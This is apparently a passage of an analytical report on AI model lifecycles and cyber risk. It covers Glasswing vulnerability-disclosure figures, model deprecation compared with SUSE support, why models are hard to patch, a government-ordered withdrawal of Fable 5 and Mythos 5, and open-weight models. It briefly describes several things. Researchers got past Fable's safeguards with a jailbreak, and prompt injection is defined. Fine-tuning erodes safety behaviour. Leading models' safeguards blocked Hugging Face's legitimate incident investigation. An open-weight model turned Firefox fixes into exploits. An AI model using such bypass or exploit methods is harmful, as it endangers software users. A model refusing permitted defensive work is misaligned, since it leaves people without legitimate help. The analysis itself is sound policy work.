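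It is hard to tell how many of those the partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German technology site, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing the fixes, which then do not appear in Anthropic's public records. Mozilla's 271 fixes suggest that a partner with its own staff and its own code can work quickly.

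Outsiders know much more about open-source software, which Anthropic has scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*) posted the dashboard's early figures to the oss-security list in May, and Anthropic (2026) has continued to update the dashboard. The table compares the May figures with later ones. "Candidates" are possible flaws that a Claude model has found, whether or not a person has checked them.

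| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of reports with a patch doubled, the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three fixes a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports. The true backlog is smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check and warns that some may be false alarms.

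Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, produced a less favorable count from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of 7,349 entries, 217 were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, and 193 had not yet gone to anyone. The rest were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

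According to KIberblick, 217 is the number of entries with the status "fixed", while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better estimate of how much software is now safer, though neither measures how many users have installed the fixes. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement for its products. But even by Anthropic's own count, maintainers have patched only about one reported flaw in eight.

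After the first progress report, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* about the lack of fixes, and thought it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. The ledger addresses part of this complaint by publishing a hash for each finding, a short code computed from the full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but it would change if anyone altered the text. Once Anthropic publishes the description, outsiders can check that it matches the hash. The hash does not show that the flaw was real or serious.

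Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, including flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Claude's severity ratings are more doubtful. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the maintainers are right, many of the unrepaired flaws matter less than Anthropic's totals suggest, but maintainers still have to spend time finding out which ones matter.

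The download program curl is an example. Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that curl's developers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. One project is not a fair sample, and curl's developers have been unusually thorough about security for years, but somebody still had to read all 34 reports.

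### Does a head start help if repairs are slow?

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to do something attackers cannot undo. Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until a developer writes a fix, distributors package it, and users install it. If a model speeds up only the search for flaws, unrepaired flaws pile up waiting for developers to fix them.

Anthropic acknowledged this in May, when it wrote that progress depended on how quickly people could verify, report and patch the flaws AI had found. It offered three explanations for the small number of patches: many flaws were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and open-source developers were overloaded, partly because of Mythos Preview. Several developers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

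The first explanation accounts for only part of the shortfall. Anthropic had sent the first 1,596 reports by 22 May, so at least 90 days had passed for all of them by 20 August. According to Garrity, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in early September. Even if all of those patches were for these early reports, about three-quarters of the reports would still have had no known patch. Some of the reports were surely false alarms, since 1,129 had been sent unchecked.

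The explanation is more convincing for the November figures. VulnCheck pointed out that the number of fixes in the ledger had risen by only 15 since September, while Anthropic had added 4,613 entries. But well over half of the entries were therefore new to the ledger, and maintainers may have had only a few weeks to respond to them. Anthropic had estimated in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws that somebody had patched, so it is a poor guide to how long the others will take.

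Delay also uses up the head start. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, either because somebody else had found the flaw first or because a developer had happened to remove it. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which Garrity attributes to findings going unreported for too long. Some duplicates may have harmless causes, but if honest researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers can probably find them too. A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is also a tempting target for thieves.

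So far, there is little sign that attackers have benefited. VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that it could attribute to Anthropic, and knew of attacks on only two. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful embargo would look much the same, since many flaws enter the catalogue only once a fix exists. The count also leaves out flaws that are still secret, which a head start is supposed to give defenders time to fix.

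Too little open-source software had been repaired by June for the repairs to have made Fable safe to release. On 22 May, Anthropic knew of 97 patches and had more than 23,000 candidate vulnerabilities. What changed after Anthropic announced the programme's expansion early in June was its confidence in its safeguards. For most open-source software, the public was therefore relying on Fable's classifiers rather than on completed repairs.

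Anthropic's best argument is that attackers were eventually going to get similar models, so the choice was between giving defenders a partial head start and giving them none. On that view, 629 patched open-source flaws and an unknown but probably much larger number in the partners' own products are a real gain, even if thousands remain. Holding the model back from everyone, including defenders, would have left all of those flaws in place.

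This argument is strongest for companies that repair their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the speed to companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source projects often depend on volunteers and have to coordinate with others before they publish a fix. The figure also suggests that many defenders can make good use of a weaker model. Anthropic said that public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse at exploiting them. Restricting Mythos may therefore have done more to keep attackers from writing exploits than to help defenders find vulnerabilities they could not have found otherwise.

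Finding more flaws in open-source software is of little use until somebody has time to deal with those already found. When Anthropic (2026) started a wider security effort called the Cyber Mission in October, it admitted that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Two months earlier, Anthropic had set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but not for a volunteer's time to check that a patch is correct and breaks nothing else.

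Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which regularly scans a project for free if its maintainers sign up. By then, Anthropic had been able to review only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Maintainers who sign up do more of the checking themselves, which removes a delay at Anthropic but adds work for people who were already short of time.

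The number of reports is also making it harder to keep flaws secret. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, because so many were arriving from all sources. Handling a report in private takes extra effort, which may not be worthwhile for a minor flaw. Distributors have to wait too, since most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger have no upstream fix to backport yet.

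## Can a model version be kept stable and repaired for years?

An AI company can keep a model version unchanged for years if it pays for the computers that run it, but it cannot repair the model the way SUSE repairs an old package. It can still repair the software around the model, such as its safeguards. In practice, companies usually replace a model after a year or two, and in 2026 Google replaced some of its models within about two months.

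### Google's version labels

Google sorts its Gemini models much as it sorts versions of Chrome. Besides "stable", "preview" and "experimental", it uses a fourth label, "latest".

| Label | What a developer gets | Notice before it changes or ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Experimental** | Recent work, released early to gather feedback; usually unsuitable for production | None promised |
| **Preview** | A model that may be used in production, usually paid, sometimes with tighter usage limits | At least two weeks |
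| **Stable** | A specific version that usually does not change; the recommended choice for most production apps | No fixed period in the definition |
| **Latest** | A name that points to the newest release of one type of model | Two weeks, by email |

The name "latest" can point to a stable, preview or experimental model. In January 2026, for example, Google pointed the "latest" names for its Pro and Flash models at two previews. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to Google's documentation, recorded in July that the two-week notice now applied only to breaking changes. A change in answer quality may not count as a breaking change.

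Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the stages in order. Google released it as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and added a paid preview on 4 April. Two revised previews followed in May and June, and the stable version came out on 17 June, 84 days after the first release. Nine days later, Google shut down the experimental version and redirected the two older previews to the stable one.

Newer models have often skipped these steps. Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash first appear in Google's changelog (Google, 2026) as "generally available", meaning ready for production. Gemini 3 Pro never got past its preview. On 26 February 2026, Google announced in the changelog that the preview would close on 9 March. This was eleven days' notice instead of two weeks, although customers may have received an earlier email.

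SLES includes "technology previews", which are similar to experimental models. According to SUSE's release notes, they come without support, may be incomplete and can disappear at any time. One preview in SLES 16.0 is a program for running AI agents. Customers can ignore it and still have a supported operating system.

### Sixteen years and 142 days

SUSE plans to release a minor version of SLES 16 every November from 2025 to 2031. According to SUSE's *Un-complicating the Clock*, versions 16.0 to 16.5 each get two years of general support, then three years of optional paid long-term support. The last version, 16.6, gets ten years of support, so the series is supported for 16 years. SUSE had in mind customers such as makers of certified medical devices and operators of industrial control systems, who rarely upgrade and for whom downtime can be catastrophic.

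The table compares these plans with several AI models. The Gemini dates are for Google's developer API.

| Version | Released | Service ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLES 16.6 | November 2031 (planned) | 2041 | 10 years |
| SLES 16.0 | November 2025 | 2030 | 5 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
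| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Not before 9 November 2027 | At least 12 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 142 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (planned) | 63 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 days |

The release notes for SLES 16.0 list end dates of 2034 for general support and 2037 with paid extensions, much later than those in either of SUSE's announcements. The table uses the dates from the announcements.

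Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash before the model's introductory price was due to end in late December. Business customers on Google's cloud platform have more time. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) still listed both 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported on 16 November. Older models also lasted longer. Google Cloud's lifecycle table lists exactly a year for Gemini 1.5 Pro and almost sixteen months for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

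When Google retires a model in this way, it may send requests for the old model to a newer one. A program that requests Gemini 3.5 Flash now gets an answer from 3.6 Flash. The program keeps working, but its owner may not notice the change. Even a close substitute can behave differently. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's announcements, warns that Gemini 4 Carbon, which will replace Argon, may use more tokens on complex tasks, making it slower and more expensive even though the two models have the same price per token.

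By contrast, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail. This is worse for a shop whose chatbot goes offline, but arguably better for a hospital that has tested one model and must not use another without checking it.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also says it doesn't expect to retire most current models before a set date, usually a year after release. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are all still in service, so a customer who has tested one of them doesn't have to switch each time a new one comes out. The 60-day promise doesn't cover models that were never publicly released, such as Mythos Preview. Anthropic marked that model as deprecated in June, two months after introducing it, and has not yet announced a retirement date.

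Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own terms there, which include a notice period and exceptions for safety or compliance. Bedrock adds no minimum period of availability. The exceptions are reasonable, because 60 days' notice would be far too long if a company discovered that a model was seriously dangerous, but they mean that customers cannot rely completely on the notice period.

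### How long "until further notice" lasted

For a while, Gemini 2.5 looked like an exception to this rapid turnover. On 18 September 2026, Google limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but said the models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". On 2 November, it deprecated two of the three main models, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and since 1 December it has sent requests for them to newer models. Of the three, only the smallest, 2.5 Flash-Lite, is still available, more than sixteen months after its release.

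Customers who had built on 2.5 Pro also had to change their programs, because its replacement, Gemini 3.8 Flash, handles calls to outside tools differently and no longer accepts some old settings. SUSE avoids such changes in the "stable" packages of SLE 16.

### Why old models cost so much to keep

SUSE pays people to maintain old Linux packages, but the packages take up little space on its servers, and customers run them on their own computers. A hosted model needs expensive AI chips, which its owner could use for a newer model. Google said it limited Gemini 2.5 because of capacity, and Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones.

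Suppose one running copy of a model needs 16 chips, and each chip costs $3 an hour. Keeping that copy available all year costs about $420,000, however few people use it. If 10,000 customers share the copy, each customer's share is about $42. If all but 100 move to a newer model, it is over $4,200. These prices are illustrative, and a real service needs several copies in case one fails, but the cost per customer still rises as users leave, which makes an old model harder to justify.

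Fast replacement makes customers leave a model version sooner. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within 106 days. Most customers have little reason to stay on the oldest of these if a newer one is better, and 3.6 Flash was also cheaper than 3.5. A new version of SLES also has improvements, but a bank may spend months testing its other software on it before upgrading.

When a company retires a hosted model, customers lose access to it because they have no copy of their own. Servers running SLES keep working after support for their version ends, though they gradually become less safe. Open-weight models are an exception among hosted models because customers can download them. Amazon plans to remove DeepSeek-R1 and several of Meta's Llama models from Bedrock on 30 March 2027, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them as long as they have suitable hardware.

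### Why a model is hard to patch

In the earlier example of a program that crashed on long file names, a reviewer could read the new line, find the other code that depended on it and test the likely effects. The patch might still cause problems, but people would know where to look for them.

A model has no line that deals with long file names or any other subject. It has billions of weights, and each answer depends on a great many of them at once. Developers can train the model further on examples of the answers they want, which is called fine-tuning. In its simplest form, each step of training is

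*w*′ = *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*),

where *w* is the list of weights, *L* measures how wrong the model is on the training examples, and *η* sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which a change to the weights would increase the error fastest, so the step goes the other way. Nothing in the formula protects the model's answers to other requests. Developers can add examples of behaviour they want to keep, but they can't list everything that a general-purpose model does.

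A fine-tuned model can therefore change in ways its developers did not intend. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, without trying to make them less safe. They then gave the models a set of harmful requests. The share that received the most harmful kind of answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Both models are now old. A developer can reduce the damage by including safety examples in the training, but in these experiments that did not remove it completely.

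Model editing, a more precise method, corrects a single fact by changing a small part of the weights. In 2024, Wanli Yang and colleagues reported that even one edit could make a model fail at many unrelated tasks. Such collapses were rare, which makes them harder to catch in testing.

Suppose a company repairs a model, then tests it on 1,000 randomly chosen requests unrelated to the repair, and none of the answers gets worse. If the true share of worse answers were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The company can therefore be fairly confident only that the share is below 0.3%. A model that answers a million such requests a day could still give up to 3,000 worse answers. More tests would narrow the range, but the company would have to repeat them after every repair.

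Developers can also put the new training into an adapter, a separate set of weights used alongside the original ones. Like a patch, an adapter is small and easy to remove. While it is in use, however, it can affect any answer, including answers that didn't need fixing.

For these reasons, companies often correct a fault by releasing another version or going back to an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. When developers complained that Gemini 3.5 Flash was too wordy, Google addressed this in Gemini 3.6 Flash, which also planned and wrote code better. Tumbleweed would handle it the same way. Customers who wanted Gemini 3.5 Flash with only shorter answers had no equivalent of SLE's backported fix.

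### Repairs around the model

A hosted model is one part of a service, and its owner can change the other parts without changing the weights. The classifiers described earlier are the clearest example. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology blocks in August, customers did not have to switch models.

Google added protection to a model that was already in use. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, and in June it added a preview of a tool that lets the model operate browsers and other programs. The tool came with configurable safety policies and a check for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. According to Tech Dev Notes, this check was off by default in August, so developers had to turn it on. Linux security fixes similarly protect only the systems where administrators install them.

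Developers can also change the system instructions, the standing directions a model receives along with the user's request. A company whose chatbot keeps giving an outdated refund policy can put the new policy there and remove it if the change causes trouble. With some Gemini models, developers can now change these instructions in the middle of a conversation. A search tool can give an old model newer facts. Routing is useful when the model should not answer a request itself, as when Fable passes risky requests to a weaker Claude model.

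These repairs are easier to test and undo than further training, but they leave the fault in the model. They resemble the firewall rules that CloudLinux used against the PHP attacks while it prepared proper fixes. System instructions are especially weak because the model may not follow them. For a fault that affects nearly every answer, such as poor reasoning, there may be nothing useful to filter.

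Because these parts can change, the word "stable" is also less reassuring. A stricter classifier can block a task that worked the day before, even though the weights are the same. Anthropic removed the settings that control the randomness of answers from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, but kept earlier versions available. A customer who needs consistent results therefore has to know about changes to the whole service.

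### Who would pay for an old model?

Some customers want a model version that stays stable for years. In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, a post on Google's developer forum, a company that used Gemini to extract data from scanned documents asked for more time before Gemini 2.0 Flash was retired. It paid about $0.40 per million output tokens for that model. The newer 2.5 Flash cost about $2.50, and the company didn't need its extra reasoning ability.

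Other users care about behaviour more than price. In the thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer wrote that only one preview of 2.5 Flash-Lite had done a particular task reliably, and that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90% of the time on it. A user in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* thought many people would pay extra for an earlier version of 2.5 Pro. Forum complaints do not show how large this market is, since satisfied users have little reason to post.

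A replacement model may also be unavailable where an app's data must stay. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app asked what to do about a model due to enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October. The app's data had to stay in Canada, and the recommended replacements seemed to run only elsewhere. Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada on 9 November, some weeks after the October date. Google has also postponed retirements. In September, Google Cloud gave the image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image another five months, until March 2027.

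Amazon has come closest to selling long-term support. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models Amazon added to Bedrock before 7 September 2026, a model usually stays available for at least six months after Amazon announces its retirement. For the last three months or more, the model's developer may charge a higher price. New customers cannot start using the model, and existing ones may lose access after 15 days without using it. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the higher price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the original price.

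Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own service in October 2025, but Amazon planned to keep it in a few Asian regions until 13 November 2026, more than a year longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic retired on 30 November, will stay on Bedrock until April 2027. Amazon does not mention the extended period in its policy for newer models. It gives six months' notice for most of those models and only 45 days for some, but customers can still arrange continued access privately with the developer.

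These customers pay for more time, whereas SUSE's long-term support customers also get repairs. At SUSE's highest level of support, its engineers help resolve defects in the product. Anthropic calls a model "legacy" when it will no longer receive updates. A customer who fine-tuned a model on Bedrock can keep using the fine-tuned version during the legacy period, but cannot fine-tune again if they find a problem.

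A long-support model is feasible if "support" means frozen weights, a fixed interface, safeguards that the company keeps up to date and an end date several years away. The customer must pay for the chips and accept that some faults will never be fixed. The company must test every safeguard change on the old model, and that work would grow with each version it supported, as it does for SUSE.

Five years of such support might suit a model that reads invoices, because the task changes little and a person or another program can check the result. It would be much less suitable for an agent with access to a company's systems, because people would have years to find new ways of manipulating the agent, and its owner could only keep adding filters. For narrow tasks, an open-weight model on the customer's own computers may be more practical, since no supplier can withdraw it, but the customer then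 has to maintain the safeguards or pay somebody to do it.

Anthropic has committed to long-term preservation of its retired models' weights and hopes to make past models available again eventually. It acknowledges that retiring a model forces users to migrate, interrupts researchers' studies and carries risks for safety and the models' welfare. Storing the weights is cheap compared with running them and keeps a later long-support service possible. However, a customer whose application stopped working on 30 November cannot use weights that are only in storage.

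## Can a released model be taken back?

A company can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within hours, but nobody can recall weights the public has downloaded. A faulty Linux package falls in between. The distributor can quickly publish a replacement, but the bad version stays on each computer until somebody installs the update.

When openSUSE put a safe version of xz back into Tumbleweed, a server with the backdoored version would have kept it until its administrator installed the update. openSUSE could not update that server itself and probably did not know it existed. Such recalls still work fairly well, because almost everyone with a backdoored package wants it gone. If a developer tried to recall a model that is good at hacking, the people who worried the developer most would also be the most likely to keep their copies.

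### How Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June 2026, days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US government restricting both models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the company disabled all access to both models late that evening.

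The order did not bar US citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic later added that the order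 had followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

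The legal basis was also unusual, because export controls normally cover goods or technical knowledge that leave the country or reach a foreigner. Fable's users received only its answers, not its weights. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it was legally unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model replies to someone abroad.

The models came back in stages:

| Date | What changed |
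|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence |
| 30 June | The government removes the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The list of 26 June included major US companies and government agencies. Reddie (2026) noted that it also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had considered the risk that the model might be diverted to somebody else and decided that the safeguards were adequate. On 1 July, Fable 5 became available again worldwide, while Mythos 5 was cleared for US organisations.

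Mythos came back before Fable even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because it had few users and the government could name them in an annex to a letter, which would have been impossible for the general public. A company that knows who its customers are can also withdraw a model from some of them and keep it available to others.

In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Fortune, 2026). With such a scale, a government could reserve a complete recall for the worst cases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Limiting a model before release avoids much of the disruption of a recall, because nobody depends on the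 model yet.

The June withdrawal shows that a hosted model can disappear quickly and completely, but it is less clear that this made anyone safer. Security teams, including those in allied countries, lost the models along with everybody else. Models with similar abilities remained on sale. On 23 June, while Anthropic's models were still switched off, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made its GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, and that it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A company also cannot recall the answers its model has already given. If somebody had used Mythos to write an attack program on 11 June, it would have worked just as well on 13 June.

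### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

The Chinese company Z.ai briefly restricted access to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities that it announced in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights only after vetted security partners had evaluated the model for two weeks. It used the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after that.

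If Z.ai changed its mind, it could delete the files from its own website, but everyone who had downloaded them could still run the model and share copies. Publishing a safer GLM-5.4 would not help much, because nobody has to switch to it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), after releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer detect and stop misuse, improve the safeguards when someone gets past them, choose the users or withdraw the model. Safeguards trained into a model do not reliably survive changes to its weights.

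Open weights also weaken the access tiers of companies that never publish theirs. If Anthropic rejects an applicant for Red Team Access, and an open-weight model can do the same work, the applicant can download that model without showing ID or attracting attention. The effectiveness of Anthropic's vetting therefore depends on what the best open-weight model can do.

### Open source code also spreads the fix

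Linux is open too, so anyone can copy and change its code, and SUSE cannot recall a package from someone who refuses to update it. But this rarely matters much, because openness also helps people repair their copies. Once PHP's developers had published their October fixes, CloudLinux could adapt them, without needing permission, to versions that the PHP project had stopped supporting years before.

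A safer version of an open-weight model spreads just as easily, but it mainly protects people other than its user. The owner of a vulnerable web server gains by installing a fix, while someone who uses a model to break into web servers gains nothing by replacing it with one that refuses to help.

Openness also creates a risk for software, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes in its source code before users get the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether a model could exploit that delay. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

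People with the right skills could already do this by hand. Now it can be done cheaply, with a model that nobody can switch off. Software makers can still respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. This puts pressure on slow release channels, because a distributor that needs another week to backport a fix now gives attackers another week to work cheaply.

### The case for open weights

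Developers still have reason to release some weights. Outsiders can study an open model much more thoroughly than a hosted one, because they can examine its internal calculations as well as its answers. AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, says that some of its own safety research depends on them.

Users also get a version that no supplier can change or retire. An open model can run inside a hospital or a law firm without sending any data to its developer. It is also often cheaper, which helps attackers as well as legitimate users. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the open-weight predecessor of GLM-5.3.

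The June withdrawal is a good argument for open weights. People all over the world lost access to a product because of a letter to one company in San Francisco, though most of them had no say and had done nothing wrong. A foreign government or business might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody in Washington can switch off.

A company's safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai has since offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with one of its models.

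Defenders of open weights also ask how much risk a release adds to what is already available. This is often called marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Suppose criminals would carry out 40 serious break-ins a year with the tools they already have, and 45 if a new model came out. The release would then cause five more break-ins a year, even if the criminals used the new model in all 45. If they could get an equally good model elsewhere, the release might cause none.

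Anthropic used this kind of argument in June when it pointed out that GPT-5.5 could find the same minor flaws as the jailbroken Fable. In September, however, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious users, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its two positions are compatible because the June case concerned known, minor flaws, while GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks.

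The answer depends heavily on what one compares the release with. Hosted models with similar hacking ability existed before GLM-5.3, but their owners could monitor customers and cut them off. A fair comparison would consider what a criminal could have got out of those models before being caught, not just their test scores. Applying the argument repeatedly is also a problem. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk, while the total risk keeps growing.

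It is too early to say how much harm open-weight models have done. Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures in October. Lambert took reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were now repairing the internet. The PHP flaws are weak evidence about open weights, since security companies found them while looking for problems to fix.

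### How long does a head start last?

If open-weight models eventually catch up, a restricted tier can only delay the spread of an ability, and the delay may be short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on 3 December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public hosted models.

Raschka took an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then found the first day a public hosted model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By December the best hosted model, Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

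*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports a longer lag in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry work for the research group Epoch AI and used its index of cybersecurity ability, on which GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places that score between those of GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

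These headline figures overstate the head start. Raschka's 93 days includes the 29 days since Kimi's weights came out, and it grows by one every day until a better open-weight model appears. Defenders need to know how long a hosted model was ahead before an open-weight one caught up, which here was 64 days. Lee and Barry similarly counted back from mid-October, but Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 around the end of August. The lag in cybersecurity was about five months when measured from that release.

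Two government bodies tested the earlier GLM-5.2. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also let them attack simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared general and cybersecurity abilities. The table gives each open-weight model's lag on its release day.

| Estimate by | Ability | Open-weight model | Comparable hosted model | Lag at release |
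|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | About 5 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
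| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

Open-weight models are not always further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cybersecurity. The trend over time is also unclear. AISI measured a cybersecurity lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so that gap seems to have narrowed, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Every estimate in the table falls between two and seven months.

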